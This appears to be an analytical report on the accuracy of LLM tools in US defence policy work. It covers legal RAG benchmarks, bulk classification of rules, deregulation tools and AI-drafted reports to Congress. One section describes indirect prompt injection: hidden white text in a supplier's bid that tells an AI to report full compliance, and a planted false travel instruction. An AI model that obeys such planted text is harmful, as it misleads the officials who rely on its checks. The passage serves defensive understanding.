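OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a basic RAG set-up that retrieved five passages, included every required point in 89.4% of its answers. The most accurate specialist tool reached 90.3% and the least accurate 62.7%, so an organisation that bought a specialist tool for accuracy could have gained about one percentage point or lost 27. The best two specialist tools cited more precisely, finding 94% and 96% of the expected references down to the paragraph, against 90.5% for GPT-5.5 with RAG. When only the article had to match, GPT-5.5 with RAG found 98.5%. None of the competition's metrics counts answers that were both correct and correctly cited.

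The competition also included a harder version, in which a simulated user warned after a long conversation that the answer might contain hallucinations. GPT-5.5's score with RAG barely changed, at 89.1%, but its score with web search fell from 89.1% to 84.8%.

Across all eight systems, an average of 31% of answers to hard questions missed at least one required point, compared with 17% for easy ones. Hard questions had about twice as many required points, and difficulty made no significant difference once Virgolin and colleagues allowed for that. Some omissions were serious. When asked whether the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market, the winning tool covered those meant for public authorities but left out the large EU databases listed in Annex X. Systems failed on that point in 36 of 48 judgements.

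Some of the other failures may be errors in the answer key. One question was whether an AI system that only organises information, or removes duplicates, for a use listed in Annex III counts as high-risk. The key required a clear "no", and nearly every tested system failed for answers such as "not necessarily". But under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system for an Annex III use is always high-risk if it profiles people, so "not necessarily" looks like the better answer. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

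Another question covered the duties, and any exceptions, for AI systems that interact directly with people. All 16 runs omitted Article 50(4), which was in the answer key. Its inclusion is debatable, because Article 50(1) contains the exceptions to its own duty, while Article 50(4) mainly concerns deepfakes and published AI-generated text. Experts can disagree about such points, so the policy owner would need to settle them before anyone scored a tool in a DoD test.

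The competition used the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, without the amendments that took effect on 27 July, so it did not test whether a tool can avoid superseded rules. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers put 200 questions to two systems holding about 73,000 Chinese rules and notices, many nearly identical but from different years or cities. One system was Google's Gemini File Search, which answers questions about documents a customer uploads. The other was the researchers' own product, DeepKnown, which records each document's status, dates and area of application and removes documents that don't apply before ranking the rest.

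DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 and Google's service 88.1. Google's service received no marks for 15 questions. It returned nothing for six, gave no citation for two, and answered seven wrongly while citing an average of 13 documents per answer. One wrong answer put a Shenzhen district's allowance for certain doctoral graduates at 80,000 yuan instead of 200,000. A long list of sources may reassure readers, but help desk staff are unlikely to open 13 documents to check one figure.

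The comparison has weaknesses. The company that sells DeepKnown ran it, and AI helped write the questions from the company's documents. The two systems also used different LLMs and indexes, so the filter may not explain the whole 9.6-point gap. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the seven wrong answers came from superseded documents. Even so, the result is relevant to DoD's move to Gemini Enterprise, another Google product, though DoD may have added its own filters.

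In the captain's case, this kind of filter would remove the 2021 passage, however well it matched her question, and leave room for chapter 9 among the top three. A simpler method is to add a line such as "superseded in 2025" to the text of each old passage. Wang and colleagues rejected this because an LLM may overlook the line, and because each new document would require reprocessing the ones it replaced. However, a filter will remove the right answer if the software records the wrong date for the current instruction. DeepKnown therefore excludes documents only when its confidence in the recorded details is high enough, and otherwise lowers their rank.

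AI tools remain largely untested on questions that no rule answers. Wang and colleagues included 13 questions that the documents could only partly answer. Google's service earned full marks on six of them and DeepKnown on 11. They drew their sample from the 420 answerable questions in a set of 460, apparently leaving out the 40 that had no answer. Staff often ask a question because the rule is hard to find, so those 40 would have been particularly useful.

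### SALUTE, a defence benchmark

A benchmark built from defence documents seems like better evidence for DoD. Park, In and colleagues (2026) created one in *SALUTE*, mainly to train and test a small LLM for military use. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, provided 96% of the project's grant support. The team collected 8,119 US military publications, more than half from the Army Publishing Directorate, and about 89,000 official news items.

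They set aside 1,200 passages from this material. An LLM wrote questions and reference answers from each passage, and GPT-5 discarded the weaker ones. This left 2,638 open questions and 973 multiple-choice questions. Five practitioners from a defence company then audited 400 of these questions and accepted them all, but a question could pass even if it failed one criterion, including factual accuracy. Depending on the criterion, 87% to 97% of the practitioners' judgements were favourable.

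| Model | Open questions (out of 100) | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small general model | 55.2 | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with RAG | 60.4 | 80.9% |
| Salute-LLM, a similar model trained on defence text | 64.5 | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 92.2% |

Another LLM marked the open answers. Two people with defence experience marked the answers to a sample of 100 questions and ranked them in a broadly similar order to the LLM.

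Only the model in the second row used retrieval; the others answered from memory. Park and colleagues conclude that retrieved evidence doesn't fully replace training on defence text. But their search index excluded the passages they used to write the questions, so the RAG system could find only related material. A DoD chatbot would normally have the governing passage in its corpus, so the 60.4 is a poor guide to how well such a chatbot would do.

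One sample answer shows the danger of relying on a model's memory. When asked about Secretary Hegseth's views on military careers, Qwen3-8B replied that the official was Lloyd Austin, Hegseth's predecessor. A model that answers from memory can likewise give last year's travel deadline.

SALUTE only partly covers administrative policy. It has four types of questions about doctrine (guidance on how forces should operate) and four about news. The type closest to regulatory work covers conditions and constraints, and makes up 533 of the 3,611 questions, or 15%. One example is when an Army airfield may serve as a bad-weather alternative for foreign aircraft, and the answer includes several permissions and limits. Salute-LLM scored 58.6 on the open questions of this type, compared with 70.1 on questions that required it to explain a concept. Park and colleagues don't report how many questions came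 from regulations.

Each question can be answered from a single passage, and the test does not score citations. It would not show whether a tool could combine chapters 3 and 9 of the travel instruction, or recognise that the 2021 version is no longer in force. The questions are also tidier than those people ask at work. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) uses 876 real questions and answers about Korean fire-safety rules from a public petitions website. DoD could build a similar test from questions staff have already sent to policy owners, including those that left out an essential fact.

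### Text planted in a source

The errors described so far are accidental, but someone can also cause errors deliberately. In a RAG system, the LLM receives its instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates the instructions from the rest. Anyone who can place text where the tool will retrieve it may therefore be able to influence the answer, a technique known as indirect prompt injection.

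A supplier could add a line to a bid in white text on a white page, telling any AI system to report that the bid meets every requirement. The contracting officer wouldn't see the line, but the software would extract it with the rest of the text, and the LLM may obey it when the officer asks for a compliance check.

Planted text can mislead a chatbot without containing a command. Somebody could publish a false copy of the travel instruction that gives a 60-day deadline, worded to closely match the questions people ask. A chatbot that searches the web might then retrieve it and cite it as genuine. This is another reason for concern about Gemini's use of cached Google results on GenAI.mil.

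Developers train LLMs to give a user's commands priority over anything in a document, and they label retrieved text so that the LLM can tell the two apart. Scanners check for hidden text and phrases that resemble commands. These measures stop many simple attacks, but attackers can reword a command until it gets through. The measures are also little help against the false travel instruction, which contains nothing suspicious except the wrong number.

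Limiting the corpus to the official issuance website works better against false rules, but it cannot protect an officer who has to upload a supplier's bid. Limiting what the tool can do is safer for that work. A chatbot that only writes answers can mislead its user, while an agent with access to email could also send documents to an outsider. Organisations can require a person to approve every such action, but this only helps if the person checks what they are approving.

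### Better models and longer inputs

Better models have already removed some of these errors. The 65% accuracy of the best legal tool in 2024 and the 89% of GPT-5.5 in 2026 are not directly comparable, because the tests used different questions and marking rules, and one regulation is much easier to search than the whole of American law. Even so, it is fairly clear that a stronger LLM is less likely to misread a passage or overlook an exception in front of it. It may also ask the captain where she had been, or notice that chapter 3 refers to chapter 9 and search again. It cannot correct a corpus that does not mark the 2021 instruction as no longer in force.

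Another remedy is to give the LLM the whole 2025 instruction, so that splitting and ranking cannot leave out chapter 9. But the LLM may still overlook the chapter. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models made less use of material in the middle of a long input. *Automated Call for Action* cites a test on US environmental impact statements in which retrieved passages gave better answers than full documents. That test dates from 2024, and current models may well do better.

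An LLM also cannot read the whole SALUTE collection at once. Its 8,119 publications contain 126 million tokens (the words and parts of words that LLMs process), or about 15,600 per publication. A model that accepts a million tokens could read around 64 publications of average length at once, less than 1% of the collection. That is ample for most single questions. For example, the recruiter's five sources on a waiver would total about 78,000 tokens at average length. The software would still have to select the right five, each in its current version.

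## Classifying rules and comments in bulk

An LLM can't process a large collection at once, but it can label all of it if software gives it one passage at a time with the same question. Offices use this method to sort rules, grants and public comments. The result is a spreadsheet with a label for each passage.

### From categories to a list

Suppose DoD wants to know which provisions of its contracting rules a statute requires. Staff first define the categories. Some provisions do not fit clearly into either "required by statute" or "not required by statute". For example, a provision might make contractors keep records for seven years under a statute that requires only "adequate" records. The statute requires some rule about records but not the seven years, so two lawyers could reasonably label the provision differently. An LLM will pick one label, and the spreadsheet will not show that the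 choice was difficult unless staff have added a category for unclear cases.

Staff then write the instructions, usually with a few labelled examples, and decide how much text to label at a time. Short passages are easier to label, but splitting the text can separate a rule from an exception two paragraphs later, as it can in RAG. The software sends each passage to the LLM with the instructions and records the label, preferably with a reason and the words in the passage that support it. The software can force every answer into a set format, which stops the LLM from adding a new category but does not make the label correct.

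Finally, staff check a sample by hand and act on the list. Checking flagged provisions shows how many flags are false, but staff also have to read some unflagged provisions to find out what the tool missed.

### The Institute for Defense Analyses paper

*Generative AI for FFRDCs* (Maiya, 2025) shows how federally funded research centres could use LLMs on long government documents. Maiya works at one such centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses, which works for DoD. The paper uses OnPrem.LLM, free software that can run on an organisation's own computers, so sensitive text need not be sent elsewhere. The software can apply one prompt to every passage of a document and export the results to Excel.

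Three of the examples concern policy work. In the first, the analyst chooses a technology and an LLM summarises the provisions on it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets much of defence policy. In the second, the LLM sorts free-text answers to surveys and government requests for information into categories. Maiya says this can cut the work "from weeks to minutes" but gives no timings, and the minutes presumably exclude the time needed to define the categories and check the labels.

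In the third example, which is closest to a review of rules, an LLM extracts references to statutes from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide rules on purchasing, to identify the parts that a statute requires. Extracting references is fairly easy, because citations have a recognisable form and software can check that each one appears in the passage. However, a citation is only a rough sign of a legal requirement, because a provision may cite a statute just to borrow a definition, or carry out a statute without naming it. The second case matters more to an office looking for rules to cut, because a compulsory provision with no citation would look optional.

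Maiya reports no accuracy figures for any of these uses. He lists hallucination and over-reliance among the risks, and recommends comparing outputs with inputs automatically and, depending on the risk, having experts review them. The paper is good evidence that a small team can do this work with free software, even on an isolated network, but it does not show how many of the labels would be right.

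### Rare categories and false flags

The categories that interest a reviewer are often rare, and this makes flags less reliable than a tool's test results suggest. The share of provisions that truly belong in a category is its base rate. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of provisions outside the category that the tool correctly leaves alone. Together they determine precision:

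precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 provisions are obsolete, a base rate of 2%. A tool with 90% sensitivity flags 180 of them and misses 20. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the other 9,800 provisions, which adds 490 false flags:

precision = (0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 0.27

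So the tool flags 670 provisions, and only 180 of them (27%) are obsolete. The same tool looks far better if obsolete provisions are common:

| Obsolete provisions in 10,000 | Flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 670 | 180 | 27% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 1,350 | 900 | 67% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,750 | 4,500 | 95% |

A supplier can truthfully report 95% precision after testing the tool on a set in which half the provisions are obsolete. An office that runs the same tool on ordinary rules, where far fewer provisions are obsolete, may find that nearly three in four of its flags are wrong.

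Even at 27% precision, the tool is useful if people read the provisions it flags before cancelling any. They would read 670 provisions instead of 10,000 and still find 90% of the obsolete ones. Cancelling all 670 unread would remove 490 provisions that somebody still needs.

The 20 missed provisions are hard to find by sampling because they are scattered among 9,330 that the tool did not flag. A random sample of 100 of those has about an 81% chance of containing none, and staff would have to read roughly 1,300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Missing them is a serious problem if the category is "duties that Congress has imposed on this office", but it hardly matters in a review meant to cut red tape, where 20 obsolete rules simply stay on the books.

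### LLMs and older tools on privacy policies

No published test appears to measure how well an LLM labels defence rules. Privacy policies offer a partial substitute, because researchers have spent years building tools to classify them. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared several of these tools with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the policies of ten popular phone apps, totalling about 53,000 words. They ran each LLM once with a short prompt that only described the task and once with a detailed prompt that included definitions.

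One task was to find contradictions within a policy, such as a promise to collect no personal information followed by a statement that the company collects email addresses. Two of the researchers judged every pair of sentences that a tool flagged and counted doubtful cases as false.

| Set-up | Pairs flagged | Real contradictions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyLint, an older tool | 5 | 0 | 0% |
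| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short prompt | 35 | 6 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2, short prompt | 44 | 4 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed prompt | 19 | 5 | 26% |

TikTok's policy contained a real contradiction. The company says it does not share personal information for a certain kind of targeted advertising, but a long sentence elsewhere in the policy allows sharing with business partners for purposes that include advertising. WhatsApp's policy produced a typical false positive. It names an Irish company as the provider for European users and an American one as the contact for privacy questions. A model flagged the two names as a conflict when given the short prompt, but not when given the detailed one.

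The researchers had no complete list of contradictions, so they could not measure recall, but their results set an upper limit on it. Together, the four LLM set-ups found 18 different contradictions, 15 of which were each found by only one set-up. The best set-up found seven, so its recall was at most 7/18, or 39%. It was probably lower, because set-ups whose findings overlap so little are likely to have missed other contradictions.

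The number of contradictions found also depended on how the prompt was laid out. When Aryal and colleagues moved the general instructions into a separate message and repeated the test, GPT-5.2 with the short prompt found 10 real contradictions instead of four. They conclude that the results did not change substantially, and the best precision did stay at about 25%, but the difference would matter to an office that needs to find the contradictions.

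Checking quotations would not have caught many of the errors. In each set-up, at least 92% of the sentences the LLMs quoted as evidence matched the policy's text, and the rest were mostly shortened or merged. The false contradictions were therefore largely made up of real sentences that did not conflict.

The LLMs did much better with a checklist. Article 13 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lists what a company must tell people when it collects their data, and the researchers marked by hand which items each policy covered. They scored the tools by F1, which combines precision and recall:

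F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The LLMs scored between 85% and 94%, against 48% for the older AutoCompliance, whose recall was only 40%. A harder check added more duties and tested whether each policy gave a legal basis for using the data. On this check, GPT-5.2 scored 60% with the short prompt and 89% with the detailed one, while the older PolicyChecker scored 69%. Written definitions accounted for most of this improvement, but on the simpler checklist they lowered GPT-5.2's score from 94% to 92%.

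In a third test, the models labelled passages in ten older policies for two subjects, the company's own collection of data and its sharing of data with others. Measured against human experts' labels, their F1 scores ranged from 70% to 79%. Aryal and colleagues compare these scores with the experts' agreement with one another, 76%, and suggest that Gemini was comparable to an extra human annotator. The comparison is loose because the 76% is corrected for chance agreement and F1 is not. The expert labels have also been public since 2016, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

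The checklist result probably carries over well to defence. DoD could use an LLM to check whether each instruction names a policy owner and assigns responsibilities, since the text either includes these details or doesn't. Contradictions would probably be harder to find than in the test. The privacy policies tested averaged about 5,000 words and stood alone, while a DoD instruction can run to 50 pages and may conflict with a statute or a service regulation in another file. Newer models may do better than the two in this test, which dates from January 2026. But many conflicts also went undetected in *Policy Central*'s test on police rules, so low recall is not limited to phone apps' privacy policies.

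### One defence law, six sets of scores

Some offices may want a score instead of a yes or no, for instance to decide which documents deserve a specialist's attention. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, gave six LLMs the same prompt and asked them to score policies on five aims. One of the policies was the AI subtitle of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026. For national security, each model scored six points from 0 to 100, including military applications, critical infrastructure and export controls, and the overall score was a weighted average. Three of the five aims show how far the models differed:

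| Model | National security | Safety and security | Industrial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.75 | 46 | 28.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5 | 43.75 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.25 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 59 | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 38.75 | 33.75 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.75 | 43.75 | 33.75 |

The models' rankings agreed far more than their scores. All six ranked national security first, and all but Grok ranked safety second. But if an office sent every text with a safety score above 40 to its safety specialists, it would send this subtitle if it used any of four of the models, but not if it used either of the other two. If the office changed models halfway through a review, the scores from the two halves would not be comparable.

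No experts scored the texts, so the study can't show which model was most accurate. Carvão and colleagues compared the LLMs with their own scoring system, which uses an embedding model to measure how similar each passage is to a description of each aim. Their system scored the subtitle between 49 and 60 on all five aims, and they argue that commercial LLMs concentrate on the main theme and neglect the others.

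The evidence for this is weak because the scoring system detects at least a little of every topic in every law. It gave Colorado's AI Act, a law against discrimination by automated systems, 54 out of 100 for antitrust. All six LLMs gave it zero, which looks more accurate. California's SB 53 appears twice in the results, with safety scores of 44 and 55. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that embedding models tend to push scores towards the middle, and that theirs does not distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts it. The second limitation would be a serious defect in sorting defence rules, where "must report" versus "need not report" can be the only difference between two provisions.

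The disagreement among the LLMs is more directly relevant than the results on phone apps because the text is a defence law. But it may exaggerate the problem, because "how much does this text concern safety?" is vaguer than "does this paragraph require a report to Congress?" The study also tested only one prompt. An office could run two or three models and have people read every provision on which the models differ, though models that agree can still make the same mistake.

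### DoD's own reviews of its rules

DoD has reviewed and cut large numbers of rules since 2025, but AI did not necessarily choose them. On 31 March 2025 Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg ordered more than a dozen components to review regulations under a presidential order of 19 February, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg initiates Pentagon’s implementation of DOGE-influenced regulatory review*. The review list contained hundreds of rules, including some on contractors' cybersecurity and on research with human subjects. For each rule, officials had to enter in a spreadsheet whether it belonged to any of the order's classes, such as unconstitutional rules or those that burden small businesses, and whether DoD should change or end it.

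Officials did this bulk classification. They had 14 working days, until 18 April, whereas DoD's timetable allows 51 workdays to cancel a single issuance. Under that pressure, some may have asked a chatbot, and the Army already had one. But the DefenseScoop article does not mention AI, so it doesn't show whether DoD used it.

The same caution applies to a larger cut. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon eliminates 2,700 rules in yearlong regulation purge* reports an announcement by Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, that DoD had eliminated 2,700 acquisition rules from the FAR and its defence supplement, the DFARS. The report does not mention AI. The Department of War's *DoW Rollout of RFO Class Deviations* (2025), an official notice from December, attributes the overhaul to executive orders and Secretary Hegseth's acquisition strategy, and describes it as carried out with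 other agencies.

*AI-Based DPCAP FAR/DFARS Change Support Tool* (2025), a paper in the proceedings of a May 2025 Naval Postgraduate School symposium, covers software to support changes to these same two sets of rules. The school's acquisition research programme supported the work. The paper is some evidence of interest in using AI for this task and makes it more plausible that AI had some part in the overhaul, but it does not show that anyone used the tool to choose the 2,700 rules.

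### The deregulation tool at the housing department

AI use is much better documented in the civilian Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which used a tool from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. A July 2025 Washington Post article, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2025), described a DOGE presentation about the "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool". The tool was to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and find those that the law no longer required. DOGE expected to mark about 100,000 of them for cutting.

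HUD used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which draws on the same reporting. That is more than 100 sections per working day. One HUD employee said the tool had made several errors, including misreading legal language. This is one person's account with no count of the errors, so it shows that the tool could misread the law but not how often.

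The forecast that half of all regulations could be cut deserves as much attention as the errors. If half of them belong in the category, about 95% of the flags raised by the tool in the base-rate example would be correct. If only 2% do, and an office cuts half its rules to meet the target, at least 96% of those cuts will be wrong, however good the software is.

The true share depends on the category. Many regulations are lawful choices that no statute compels, so "not required by law" might well describe half of them. But that label, even when correct, is not a reason to repeal a rule, because the rule can still be useful. For example, people may rely every day on a safety standard that an agency adopted under a general power to protect the public, even though it is not strictly required.

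DOGE's instructions to HUD staff made false flags more dangerous. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes documents that presented elimination as "the default case" for the department's lawyers and policy staff, based on the tool's recommendations. If reviewers had time to read only half of the 670 flagged provisions and judged all of those correctly, keeping the unread provisions by default would leave about 90 obsolete ones in force, while eliminating them by default would remove about 245 useful ones. Automation bias would increase the losses under default elimination, since reviewers would also accept some of the false flags that they did read.

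A similar tool might have reached DoD. WIRED, as quoted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*, reported that DOGE associates at HUD had developed a deregulation tool called SweetREX, apparently the same software or closely related, and planned to offer it to other agencies. This plan does not show that DoD accepted the tool.

### Grants and training material

DOGE also used ChatGPT to flag federally funded diversity initiatives, according to court documents cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). It cancelled a museum's $350,000 grant to replace its heating and air-conditioning system. This is not, on its face, a diversity programme, so ChatGPT seems to have flagged the grant wrongly and DOGE seems to have acted on the flag. Perhaps the application mentioned visitors or access, but Rogelberg does not give ChatGPT's reply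 or say who reviewed it. A single cancelled grant also doesn't show what proportion of the flags were wrong.

The closest defence case concerns CamoGPT, the Army's chatbot. WIRED reported in March 2025 that the Army's Training and Doctrine Command was using it to find references to diversity, equity and inclusion in training material, so AI use in DoD is documented here rather than assumed. Accuracy is harder to judge, because a passage can use these terms without stating a policy. "Diversity" in a radio manual can mean sending one signal over two antennas, and a course on discrimination law has to describe discrimination. An LLM should handle the radio manual better than a keyword search would. Whether it flags the law course depends on its instructions, and a prompt that asks for any passage related to diversity will catch it.

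Both cases involved a category with political meaning and no agreed boundary. Unless someone with authority defines in writing what such a category includes, staff cannot measure how consistently a model applies it, and the model's interpretation in effect becomes the policy.

### Sorting public comments

Offices usually analyse public comments to learn which concerns are common, so some wrong labels do little harm as long as they don't change the overall result. The UK government's Consult tool works on this basis. It proposes themes from the responses to a consultation, officials correct the themes, and an LLM then assigns each response to one or more of them.

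The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, which covered cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers and drew more than 2,000 responses. Officials also reviewed every response by hand. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in May 2025 that the tool and the reviewers agreed most of the time, and that their differences had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. This comparison is better evidence of reliability than a claim about time saved, because people checked the tool's labels. However, the finding comes from the department that built the tool, and a consultation on cosmetic procedures probably needs less specialist knowledge than one on defence contracts.

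A stable ranking is also an easy standard to meet. If 900 responses mention safety and 300 mention cost, a tool could mislabel 100 of each and still put safety first. Similarly, when Carvão and colleagues sorted 883 AI policy documents by main theme, two LLMs and their own system produced broadly similar totals for three of the five themes, but totals can match even when the systems have assigned different documents to each theme.

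The most important comment on a proposed defence contracting rule may be the only one of its kind. If one supplier out of 2,000 points out that the draft contradicts a statute, that comment barely affects a ranking of themes, and an LLM may file it under "compliance costs" with 400 others. DoD could reduce this risk by having the tool separately flag every comment that alleges a legal conflict or a factual error, and having a lawyer read them all. Most of the flags would probably be false because such comments are rare, but overlooking a valid objection would be much worse than reading a few dozen extra comments.

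## Drafting reports and rules, and checking the drafts

After officials have sorted the comments on a proposed rule, an LLM can also revise the text. It can produce a first draft of a rule, a manual or a report to Congress within minutes. Once an official signs the document, readers treat every sentence as the department's own statement, including any that nobody in the department has checked.

### From source files to signature

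A report to Congress begins with a requirement in a statute. A defence act might, for example, require a yearly report on what DoD spent on spare parts for a helicopter, how many aircraft it grounded for lack of parts and what it plans to do about the shortage. Before drafting begins, staff have to find each requirement and assign it to an office, so faster drafting does not shorten this stage. Elizabeth Field, formerly of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, said in 2023 that officials typically read the defence statutes "almost line by line". Finding and assigning the requirements could take three to six months, although some reports are due within a year, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*.

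The responsible office then collects documents and figures from the services. An action officer uploads them to GenAI.mil, perhaps with last year's report as a model, and asks for a draft. If the files are too long for the LLM to read at once, the software has to select passages from them, much as in RAG, and can leave an important figure out of the text it passes to the LLM. The officer corrects the draft and sends it to other offices for comment. Lawyers and security staff read it, and a senior official signs it.

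Each of these readers can catch errors, but most of them see less of the evidence than the action officer did. A lawyer may have only the draft and the statute. The signatory may have a two-page summary, possibly written by a second chatbot. Nobody has compared the figures with the files if the action officer trusted the LLM and everyone else assumes that the officer made the comparison.

### What officials claim about reports to Congress

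The best-known claim about this work comes from Emil Michael, DoD's under secretary for research and engineering. At a think tank on 12 June 2026, he described loading "all the papers" for a yearly report into GenAI.mil and getting a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time (transcript in Hudson Institute, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026). He offered this as an example of how people use the platform, but did not name a report or say whether anyone had timed the work.

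The two figures may also cover different things. If the 200 hours include collecting data from other offices and answering their comments, an LLM cannot replace most of that time. If they cover only writing, the saving is more plausible, but the whole job still takes much longer than five hours.

Even so, the potential time savings are attractive. The number of reports that Congress requires from DoD rose from about 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures that Rogelberg cites. Saving 195 hours on each of 1,400 reports would free 273,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of 140 people. This is only an indication of the possible savings, because Michael did not claim that 200 hours was typical.

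When the interviewer asked about hallucinations, Michael replied that "there's risks in everything" and pointed to training and written policies. He said 50,000 people had taken an hour-long course with Google and others were on a waiting list. Those 50,000 were about 3% of the 1.5 million users he claimed for the platform. He also compared the rules for AI with those for a web browser. The comparison doesn't fit this risk very well, because browser rules mostly control what staff look at and don't cover errors such as a wrong total in a report.

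Michael gave no error rate. In a December 2024 summary of its task force's work on generative AI, the Department of Defense (2024) had already listed hallucinations among the known shortcomings that impeded broad use. It added that developers were beginning to address them. Ars Technica describes DoD's process for checking AI-written reports as unclear, and the department did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment. Congress relies on these reports to oversee military spending, so an undetected error could mislead the committee that decides a programme's budget.

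Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in Michael's directorate, told a similar story in April. A team that owed Congress a report was short-staffed, so he told it to use GenAI.mil and "do the best you can". About a week later, the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). He didn't identify the report either.

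The verdict came from the people who had produced the report, and they gave it to the official who had told them to use the tool. They may have been right, since LLMs are good at clear prose and consistent structure, but a well-written report can still contain wrong figures. A better test would be to have committee staff compare several years' reports without knowing which one was written with AI. Glassman told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when PCs replaced typewriters. That is fair for the department's overall productivity, but anyone with the source files can count the errors in a single report.

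### Army doctrine

The Army has been more open about how its doctrine writers use AI, including what goes wrong. Most of the detail comes from the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* reports that the directorate's writers began with CamoGPT, because at first no other tool had access to controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not classified), and later moved to GenAI.mil. The article lists ChatGPT among the tools they used there, but Vincent dates ChatGPT's arrival on the platform to 31 August 2026. The writers may have had early access, or the article may be wrong on this point.

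Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, an Army doctrine writer, gives AI software 10 to 30 reports from exercises and asks what they have in common. He also asks it to rewrite passages so that a high school senior could follow them. Another tool, built in the Army's data platform Vantage, searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, which could once take a new writer days. AI contributes less to the finished prose. In one case, it produced three paragraphs and the writers kept one sentence, which McMahan called "really powerful and useful" in DVIDS's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*.

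Rewriting a rule to make it more readable can change what it requires. Suppose a draft says, "Commanders must report losses within 24 hours unless reporting would reveal the unit's position." A simpler version might read, "Commanders should report losses within 24 hours." The duty has become advice, and the exception has disappeared. A reviewer who reads only the new version would find nothing obviously wrong.

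Writers using AI at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, are publishing a new field manual on intelligence, FM 2-0, after 11 months. Adam Wells, one of the writers, says in KGUN 9's *How AI is helping US Army doctrine writers create training manuals faster* that a manual used to take two to two and a half years. However, the writers had been using AI for only about six months, so they probably did the first five months' work without it.

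At the old pace, those five months would have covered about a fifth of the job. To explain the whole gain, AI would have had to make the rest go three to four times faster, which is hard to reconcile with McMahan's description of "shaving at the margins". Other changes probably account for much of the gain. Wells spoke of "our current practices" and did not credit AI with all of it. This is also only one manual, and manuals vary in how hard they are to write.

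Both groups are cautious about accuracy. One AI-generated question for a doctrine test relied on an outdated manual, and the person preparing the test caught the error only because they knew the subject. Richard Creed, the directorate's head, told DVIDS that "humans will review every line" an LLM produces. Wells said that AI was still far from able to produce complete doctrine and that human experts should check its output.

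His team also uploads other organisations' manuals to create AI "subject matter experts" that produce rough drafts, then finds real experts to check them. This lets the team start a draft when no specialist is available. But a specialist who is given a draft may only correct what is there, whereas writing from scratch would make them think about what the manual should contain.

### How drafts go wrong

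McMahan told Task & Purpose that the hallucination doctrine writers see most often is an invented source. He said he is paid to check such sources, and gave the example of a 1994 *Military Review* article by a Colonel Jones that writers look for and find does not exist.

Other organisations have also published invented sources. A July 2025 report by the consulting firm Deloitte cited academic papers that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judge, according to Fortune (2025). The 237-page report, which cost about $290,000, covered the computer system that Australia's employment department uses to automate penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte refunded part of its fee and issued a corrected version, dated 26 September, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model (Fortune, 2025).

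Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. But Christopher Rudge, the University of Sydney academic who spotted the errors, argued that nobody could trust recommendations with such a flawed foundation, according to TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI*. An invented reference does not make a recommendation wrong, and findings from examining the computer system itself may well be correct. However, a reader can no longer tell which parts have evidence behind them without redoing the research that the government paid Deloitte to do.

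A similar problem emerged in a Deloitte report on health care for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Shibu (2025), in *This Government Paid Deloitte $1 Million for a Report*, says it was 526 pages long and cost nearly C$1.6 million. Deloitte said that AI had not written the report and had supplied only a limited number of citations. Even this limited use is risky, because an LLM asked for a reference to support an existing sentence can invent one that fits perfectly.

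Invented references can survive review because they look right. According to PolitiFact, those in a White House report on children's health had correct formatting, the names of reputable journals and realistic document identifiers. In most of these cases, outsiders exposed the errors after publication. Some reports to Congress contain classified or sensitive material, so outside academics may never be able to check them.

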